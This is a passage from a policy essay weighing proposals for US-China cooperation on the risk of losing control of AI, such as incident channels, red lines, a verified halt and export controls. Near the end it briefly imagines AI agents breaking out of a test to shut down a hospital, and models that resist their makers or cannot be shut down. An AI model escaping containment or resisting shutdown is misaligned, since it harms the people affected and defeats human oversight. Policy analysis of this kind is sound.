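On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department did part of what McGuire recommends. Companies now need an American licence to ship the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre. The rule also sets new requirements for overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to firms with headquarters in China, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

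The Foreign Ministry angrily accused Washington of overstretching national security and breaking the consensus between the two sides. Xi was much milder. He met Trump at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, and said the two countries should manage disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

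According to China, the meeting also produced the pledge of more cooperation on AI, so the tighter chip controls didn't end discussions, at least in that first week. Xi had also agreed to the Geneva talks a month after Biden tightened the controls in October 2023. Both cases are evidence against the prediction that Beijing will walk out of safety talks over chips.

The dates don't support crediting the pressure with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Bessent had listed human control of military decisions as a topic on 10 November, six days before the rule came out. He also told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", Reuters reported.

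Xi had other reasons to stay calm. Under a tacit bargain, Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals to America. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing could see the divisions within the administration and regarded Trump as its "best option" for stopping further controls. Beijing also had leverage because its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire later that month.

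Washington wasn't trying to influence the safety talks either. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said the rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The department was under pressure at home after reports that it had overlooked smuggling, and Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal connected to one of the company's partners in Singapore. No American official publicly offered to soften the rule in exchange for a Chinese promise on AI safety. Three days of summit diplomacy can't test McGuire's theory, which is about what Beijing does after it has fallen far behind and concluded that it can't recover.

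A fair test of McGuire's argument would take a few years. The argument would look right if the gap widened and Beijing then offered to limit what its laboratories train. If Beijing instead spent those years building its own chip industry, Washington would have lost its leverage without gaining anything. Investors seemed to expect Beijing to build up its chip industry. The day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent, while those of China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9 per cent. An expert comment from April, Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), had argued that hardware controls wouldn't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

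### Does pressure make safety look like containment?

Many Chinese officials suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way of holding China back, and US restrictions on chip exports give them good reason to.

In September, Chinese state media criticized Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down AI, which called for cooperation with China on a global slowdown but also for keeping the restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). China Daily called the American companies' calls for moderation a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). These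 are propaganda outlets and would probably have found something to dislike in any essay by an American executive, but Amodei's support for the chip restrictions made this one easy to criticize.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, concludes that chips and AI safety have to be kept apart, and she wouldn't trade chips for safety promises in either direction. She thinks Beijing already takes the risks seriously, and that the hard part is persuading its officials that AI safety isn't "another name for holding China back".

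McGuire would probably reply that Beijing is suspicious whatever Washington does. Chinese strategists distrusted arms control long before anyone restricted chips, and loosening the controls would give China more computing power without making it more trusting. He also wants to keep export controls off the agenda of any dialogue, so in a narrow sense he agrees with Thorbecke. The agreement he proposes with China wouldn't rest on trust, since China would comply because it feared being caught.

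This reply works against anyone who hopes to win Beijing's trust by being generous with chips, but it is a weaker defence of McGuire's own plan. He writes openly that the aim is to preserve America's lead and convince China that it can't catch up, and Chinese officials can read his articles. If they suspect that an AI treaty would lock in American superiority, they would be right about the one he proposes. They might still discuss incident channels, as Beijing did in November, because a channel gives nothing away. Letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres is a much bigger step, and they would have to believe that the inspectors were there for safety.

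### Using Chinese worry to move Washington

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse (2025) of Concordia AI tries to influence Americans by disputing an argument he hears in their policy and technology circles: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" If China does care, Americans can't use its supposed indifference to excuse their own carelessness.

Tse has plenty of evidence that Beijing cares about some kind of AI risk. China's national emergency response plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. Tse also quotes Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whom Musk reportedly met, who said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can step on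 the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control.

Most of this evidence shows that China regulates AI, which many Americans still don't know. Much less of it concerns loss of control, because a regulator can remove 3,500 products even if none of them could resist a shutdown. In Ding's metaphor, a driver wants good brakes so that he can go faster.

MIRI's collection is more relevant because it includes passages about the right kind of danger, one of them about racing. It too quotes Ding, who warned in the same Davos speech that "reckless competition among countries" would bring on a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. It also quotes version 3.0 of the Chinese standards committee's safety framework, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether its speed and direction may exceed human control.

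But Washington's usual excuse has changed from "China doesn't care" to "China won't slow down", and a Chinese official can care a great deal and still refuse to slow down. None of the statements in MIRI's memo is an offer to slow a Chinese laboratory. Most are calls for global rules, preferably under the United Nations. David Sacks could accept every quotation in the memo and keep saying that China had "already rejected" a slowdown.

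What Beijing rejected in September is debatable, though. Amodei's proposal would have slowed development while keeping China short of chips, and nobody in the American government has offered a slowdown on equal terms. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, takes this view in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, where she says that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her argument answers Sacks better than a list of Chinese warnings does, because it explains why the same government might refuse one deal and accept another, but it isn't evidence that Beijing would accept a slowdown on equal terms.

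So far the appeal to Chinese worry has had no visible effect on the White House. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America.

### How Beijing can use American worry

China has leverage over the United States too. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It called for the two countries to jointly draw a line between security threats and mere competition, and for proof that American rules bind American companies. It also called for Washington to investigate companies like Anthropic, have outsiders audit them, and publish how they identify users, before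 asking China to restrict its models.

The post also accused Anthropic's Claude of secretly monitoring users and described Washington's proposed "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

These conditions make sense as a bargaining position only if Washington wants something from Beijing. American officials were worried about dangerous models and were discussing how to get China to restrict them, which gave Beijing a chance to ask for something in return. Separating security from competition could help China argue against chip controls, and the demand for proof would subject American companies to scrutiny before any Chinese company had to accept it.

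Beijing didn't insist on its conditions. Three weeks later He Lifeng met Bessent in Manhattan, with no public sign that Washington had ordered the audits, and within days the two governments had agreed on the incident channel. Perhaps the conditions applied only to something more ambitious, but Beijing seems to have wanted the September agreements enough to drop its demands, or never to have meant them very seriously.

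Beijing could also benefit from American fear by doing nothing. Center told WVIA that Chinese leaders who took AI safety seriously would see the American companies' warnings as a "blinking warning" about their own laboratories, which are only a few months behind. But from a competitive point of view, they might see a "window of an opportunity" to let Americans argue about whether their systems are safe while Chinese companies kept selling models around the world. Those companies are well placed to do so, since about 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, which developers build by adapting existing ones, now start from a Chinese model, according to Trivium China.

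Washington knows less about Xi's fears than Beijing knows about America's. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their worries in detail, along with reports on their own accidents, and members of Congress argue about them in public. This openness is good for safety, but it also lets Chinese negotiators learn fairly precisely what American companies fear.

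## What happens to each proposal if the premise is wrong or out of date?

The premise could be wrong in one respect and right in the others. Beijing might fear losing control of AI and still refuse every limit on its own laboratories, or it might accept limits now and want to escape them in five years. For each of the five claims, the table below shows what happens to each proposal if that claim fails.

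"Keeps" means the proposal would still do much of the good its supporters expect. "Loses" means it would do little good but little damage. "Harms" means the United States would end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

| Proposal | Beijing doesn't fear losing control | It fears this no more than Washington does | The fear doesn't reach those who decide | They won't accept limits | The fear doesn't last |
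|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| **Technical briefings and published safety research** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| **Reassurance** | Loses | Keeps | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| **Human control of weapons** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| **Capability red lines** | Harms | Keeps | Harms | Harms | Harms |
| **A verified halt** | Loses | Keeps | Loses | Loses | Harms |
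| **Beall's bargain** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Loses | Keeps |
| **Pressure first** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| **Arguments aimed at Washington** | Harms | Keeps | Loses | Loses | Loses |

Every proposal keeps its value if Beijing fears losing control no more than Washington does. The proposals therefore depend very little on the comparison between the two governments, though it gives the premise much of its appeal. The comparison would matter to a plan that offered American restraint in exchange for concessions from a more frightened Beijing, but neither Beall nor McGuire proposes quite that.

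### The cells that people might dispute

An incident channel would still be useful if China's leaders aren't afraid of runaway AI, because they would want to know whether a break-in at a Chinese power company was an attack. Triolo told VOA that a channel could remain useful in tense periods, though its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Beijing could use the channel to describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident, but it could also do that through an embassy.

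R. David Edelman, a former American cyber diplomat, makes a similar case for military talks in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026). He imagines a downed plane, or a rogue anti-aircraft system that uses some AI, and two governments that can't explain to each other what happened. A government can want to prevent a war that starts this way without believing in runaway machines, so rules on human control of weapons mostly keep their value. But a broad rule covering every military decision is riskier than the nuclear pledge, because if American forces obeyed it and Chinese forces didn't, American forces would act more slowly and gain nothing.

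Publishing safety research looks less attractive if Beijing fears only that AI will cause political trouble. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. A method for making models obey their developers could also help those developers enforce censorship. But *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that China already seemed increasingly confident of controlling what its chatbots say, so American papers probably wouldn't add much to that control. Published research can also be useful even if China's leaders aren't interested, because an engineer can use it without asking anyone, whereas a briefing needs listeners who can change something.

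Reassurance would lose its value but do no harm, because Brundage and Werner's version requires little of Washington and the software repairs would help Americans anyway. It would do harm if Washington tried to calm Beijing by holding back American models.

Capability red lines do worse in the table than a verified halt, although a halt demands much more, because the halt requires inspections. A government that did not fear losing control of AI could sign a ban on self-improving AI, continue its own research, and benefit from the American slowdown, since neither side can yet check the other's laboratories. Scher and colleagues would not start a halt without inspectors and registered chips. If Beijing did not fear losing control, it would probably refuse to sign, which would do Washington little harm. If it signed for some other reason, such as the veto it would gain, the inspections would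 still hold it to the agreement.

A halt would fail most badly if Beijing's fear faded several years in and China withdrew, because the United States would by then have given up much of its lead. The United States would at least know that China had left, whereas a country that secretly broke an unverified red line might go undetected for a long time.

Beall's bargain covers both weaponised AI and runaway AI, so the half on weaponised AI would still be useful if Beijing fears only misuse. The bargain loses most of its value if Beijing won't accept limits, because cooperation would then consist only of warnings and talks, which the incident channel and the dialogue already provide.

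McGuire's plan to put pressure first keeps its value in every column of the table because he assumes Beijing isn't frightened enough to bargain. His plan still depends on China giving in once it is two years behind, which the table doesn't test. The bigger danger for his plan is that the premise is true, because Washington would then spend years pressuring a government that might already have accepted limits. Edelman asks whether American restrictions and statements have created a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by strengthening the economic nationalists in Beijing, and says we may never know.

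People who cite Chinese fear to persuade Washington face a different risk. If they tell Congress that Beijing fears runaway AI, and it turns out that Beijing fears chatbots discussing Tiananmen Square instead, Sacks will have an easy reply. This could also weaken good arguments for regulating American laboratories, even though those arguments never depended on China.

### If Washington becomes as worried as Beijing

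The premise can also become outdated, for example if American worry rises, as it has somewhat. Parts of the Trump administration were "spooked" by the newest models and over the summer came to accept a loose federal framework for releasing them, according to the Los Angeles Times. In September Trump was still calling concern about AI's dangers a "hoax". Two months later in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it", according to VOA. This is a small change, and it may not last.

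Capability red lines and a verified halt would benefit most from a further rise in American worry. Mutual restraint depends on the less worried government, so more worry in Washington would help even if Beijing's stayed the same. Congress might also accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which is hard to imagine now. The incident channel would be easier to run, because a worried Congress would be more likely to make companies report accidents.

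Other proposals would gain less. Fear of runaway AI would give a president no new reason to promise that America won't stir up dissent in China. McGuire's plan would be harder to follow, because a frightened government would want a deal before his controls could take effect. Americans who quote Chinese officials to Washington would no longer need to do so.

American fear of AI makes a halt more likely if Americans fear an accident at home, but can make it less likely if they fear Chinese models. Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September that "You cannot do safety from second place". An official who holds this view could become far more worried about AI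 and conclude that America should build it faster.

### If American worry fades again

American worry could fall as quickly as it rose. Trump has two years left in office. He told Xi in Shenzhen that nothing would go wrong between them while both were in power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A policy that relies on the two leaders getting along may end when either leaves office.

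A year without a public accident could have the same effect as an election. Laboratories might have become safer, or they might have stopped admitting to failures. Requiring large AI companies to report incidents, which a warning channel would need anyway, would help officials tell which.

If officials lose interest in the risk, the proposals that still matter will be those that produced something lasting. Published research remains available, and a law on incident reporting stays in force until Congress repeals it. A joint statement on the risk of losing control produces very little that lasts. Worried officials in Washington would therefore do well to use a year of high concern to work on laws, staff and inspection tools that their successors could use.

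### If Beijing's worry fades as China catches up

Chan thinks China is more willing to discuss an agreement when it seems to be falling behind, which suggests that it would lose interest as it caught up. Singer and Sheehan describe nearly the opposite pattern in China's domestic rules, where the Party loosens control of technology when it feels weak and tightens it when it feels strong.

They describe how this worked after 2020. Chinese companies dominated the market for facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, and many in the Party believed China had largely caught up in AI. The government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and brought in strict rules for recommendation algorithms. Then ChatGPT showed that China was behind, just as growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022. In April 2023 regulators proposed making developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data,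 which is effectively impossible. After scholars and companies objected, the regulators issued softer rules in July. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 brought back confidence and some of the controls. Zhejiang officials reportedly began screening the company's investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports.

This history doesn't show that a confident China would worry more about runaway AI, because most of the controls were about information, company power and state secrets. Singer and Sheehan also point out that the pattern has been harder to apply since 2025, because Chinese AI has been strong while the economy has been weak.

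But there are other reasons to expect Beijing's fear to grow as its models improve. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a report by CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, that rates loss of control a "medium-low priority". CAICT thinks it would be extremely severe but is unlikely soon because the technology is immature, so it recommends long-term monitoring. Stronger Chinese models would weaken that reason for thinking it unlikely.

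China also benefits from being behind the United States in AI. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reports that several Chinese experts told him the Americans would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Silicon Valley's usual estimate puts the leading Chinese models about six months behind, so Chinese officials may think they would have time to react. If China caught up, it could no longer expect the Americans to encounter the danger first.

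If China catches up with the United States in AI, its leaders could become more afraid of losing control of it but less willing to bargain over that risk, because they would have more to give up and less need of American goodwill. Technical exchanges would still work well in that case, since worried leaders could use them without signing anything, but it might be too late for a treaty.

### If the accident happens in China

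No Chinese laboratory has publicly admitted to anything like the Hugging Face attack. If Chinese AI agents broke out of a test and shut down a hospital in Wuhan, Chinese officials could become much more cautious about AI within a week. Beijing might then ask for the red lines and inspections it now avoids. Washington could take advantage of this only if it had a draft agreement and some working inspection tools ready, because the fear might not last through years of negotiation.

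The effect would depend on whose model was at fault and who was harmed. If an American system damaged Chinese infrastructure, the result would probably be demands for limits on American companies. If a criminal used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the attack would embarrass Beijing. Webster compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid. Washington might respond with sanctions rather than an offer of talks.

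Even a frightening accident in China might not lead to an agreement with the United States. Webster thinks a major incident could make officials stop the most advanced open-weight releases, though not necessarily all open-weight releases. They might also decide it was enough to filter dangerous information out of training data or train models to refuse more requests. None of these responses would involve the United States. Officials might also hide the accident, and the first sign of it abroad could then be an unexplained change in the rules for Chinese laboratories.

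### How sure does Washington need to be?

Washington can act on the premise without being certain of it. Let p be the probability that the claims a proposal depends on are true. Let g be the gain from acting if they are true, and k the loss from acting if they are false. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × k, or in other words when

p > k ÷ (g + k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technical briefing would bring a gain of 10 if Beijing took it seriously and a loss of 1, in wasted time and leaked detail, if it didn't. Washington should go ahead if it thinks there is more than about a 9 per cent chance that Beijing will take it seriously. Suppose also that an unverified red line would bring a gain of 20 if both countries kept it and a loss of 30 if only the Americans did. Washington would then need to be more than 60 per cent confident that Beijing would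 keep it.

The briefing depends at most on one of the five claims, that Beijing has the fear. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the briefing's p is therefore at least 80 per cent. The red line depends on every claim except that Beijing is the more worried of the two, so its p is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, if the claims are independent. Someone who is fairly optimistic about every part of the premise should therefore hold the briefing and reject the red line.

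Washington can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a true premise, which in the red-line example would forfeit a gain of 20. If Washington is 60 per cent confident in the premise, refusing and agreeing have the same expected loss of 12 (0.6 × 20 and 0.4 × 30). At 70 per cent, refusing has the larger expected loss, 14 compared with 9.

Refusal can also do damage. If Beijing took refusal as proof that America meant to race, it might speed up its own laboratories. If this did another 25 in damage to the United States, the gain from acting would rise from 20 to 45, because it would include the damage avoided, and the threshold would fall from 60 per cent to 40. Supporters of outreach often stress this kind of damage, while sceptics stress the danger of restraining America alone. The calculation has to include both, and its reliability depends on the guesses used.

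### Making a proposal less dependent on the premise

Reciprocal steps can make a risky proposal worth trying. In the earlier red line example, if the chance that Beijing means to keep the red line is rounded to 40 per cent, committing to it at once would lose 10 on average. Suppose Washington instead began with a small step that lost 1, and went further only if Beijing answered with something comparable. If Beijing would answer 90 per cent of the time when it meant to keep the red line, and 20 per cent of the time when it didn't, an answer would raise Washington's confidence from 40 to 75 per cent. The whole plan would then gain 2.6 on average.

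In the first step, Washington has to ask for something that an insincere government would find hard to give. If such a government would answer half the time, an answer would raise Washington's confidence to only about 55 per cent. Washington should then stop, having lost 1. A joint statement would be a poor test because either government could easily sign one. A much better test would be a Chinese account of a failure in a Chinese laboratory, given in return for an American briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

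Washington could start with small steps. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes how the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear enough to scare American researchers away. The Commerce Department could publish a page explaining which conversations about safety testing are lawful. The page would cost almost nothing, and the department could withdraw it.

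Washington should take some steps even if Beijing doesn't reciprocate. If an American system is about to damage a Chinese power grid, for example, Washington should warn Beijing whether or not Beijing warned it last time, because Beijing could retaliate if it isn't told.

Expiry dates are useful where one side would lose a lot if the other broke its promise. The two governments already use one in their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. An expiry date lowers the break-even probability when Washington can renew an agreement that works and drop one that doesn't. If a one-year limit cut the loss from 30 to 10, and renewals kept the gain at 20, the break-even probability would fall from 60 per cent to 33. It would not change if the limit reduced the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

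Every renewal also gives each side a chance to demand something unrelated, such as chips or minerals. An expiry date therefore works better for red lines than for an incident channel, which the two governments might need most just after a quarrel.

### Signs that should change the estimate

Officials should write down in advance what would change their minds, because people can make almost any event in Chinese politics fit either view after it happens. Recent reassessments of Chinese intentions allow that Beijing could shift in either direction. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance open models against security. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of a later article by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang describes Chinese technology and policy circles as sceptical of a slowdown, much as Americans are, but not flatly opposed to it.

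The makeup of China's delegation to the talks is the easiest sign to observe. Confidence in the premise should rise if the delegation includes people who test models and an official who can give orders to Chinese laboratories. It should fall if China sends only diplomats or trade officials and they return to the subject of chips. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that one of the real questions about the hotline is who sits at each end.

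Elmgren and colleagues also suggest watching CnAISDA's role within China. When they wrote in October 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and it mainly represented China abroad. They would take a bigger domestic role as stronger evidence that the leadership was focused on the risks of frontier AI.

Whether Beijing restricts its own laboratories matters more than which delegates it sends, because restricting them out of fear would require a sacrifice. Elmgren and colleagues propose checking whether Chinese developers keep their promises. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments similar to those developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that May. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

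They also noticed that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. A reader commented under the article that this was misleading, because the second round was only a plan for future work and DeepSeek had already reported how it carried out the first. The dispute shows how little we can learn from signatures. A law that let inspectors stop a training run would be much clearer evidence, as would a company missing a release date because of such a law.

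Foreigners most often discuss Beijing's treatment of open-weight releases as a sign of how much it fears losing control of AI, but that sign is easy to misread. In December 2024, The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* argued that the Party's alarm about rogue AI was hard to reconcile with letting anyone with a server run powerful models. Twenty months later, Webster observed that the releases had continued. He compared the wait for a crackdown to American scholars' long wait for China to become a democracy.

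China's continued release of open models is weak evidence against the premise, because Beijing has strong industrial reasons to allow it. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops* that cheap open models spread quickly, and that wide use helps Chinese developers improve them despite a shortage of chips. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone. A government could be quite worried about runaway AI and still not want to give up these benefits while it thought the danger was years away.

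A move towards closed models wouldn't prove much either. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed in 2026, probably for business reasons, according to Webster, but went back to releasing its top models with Qwen 3.8. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which companies release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in China.

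Beijing's reasons for such a system would matter more than the system itself. Keeping the best models in China would stop foreigners from using them, but a model that resisted its makers would be just as dangerous there as abroad. Export restrictions alone should therefore raise confidence in the premise only a little. It would be much stronger evidence if reviewers also withheld a model from Chinese users and said they did so because they weren't sure anyone could shut it down.
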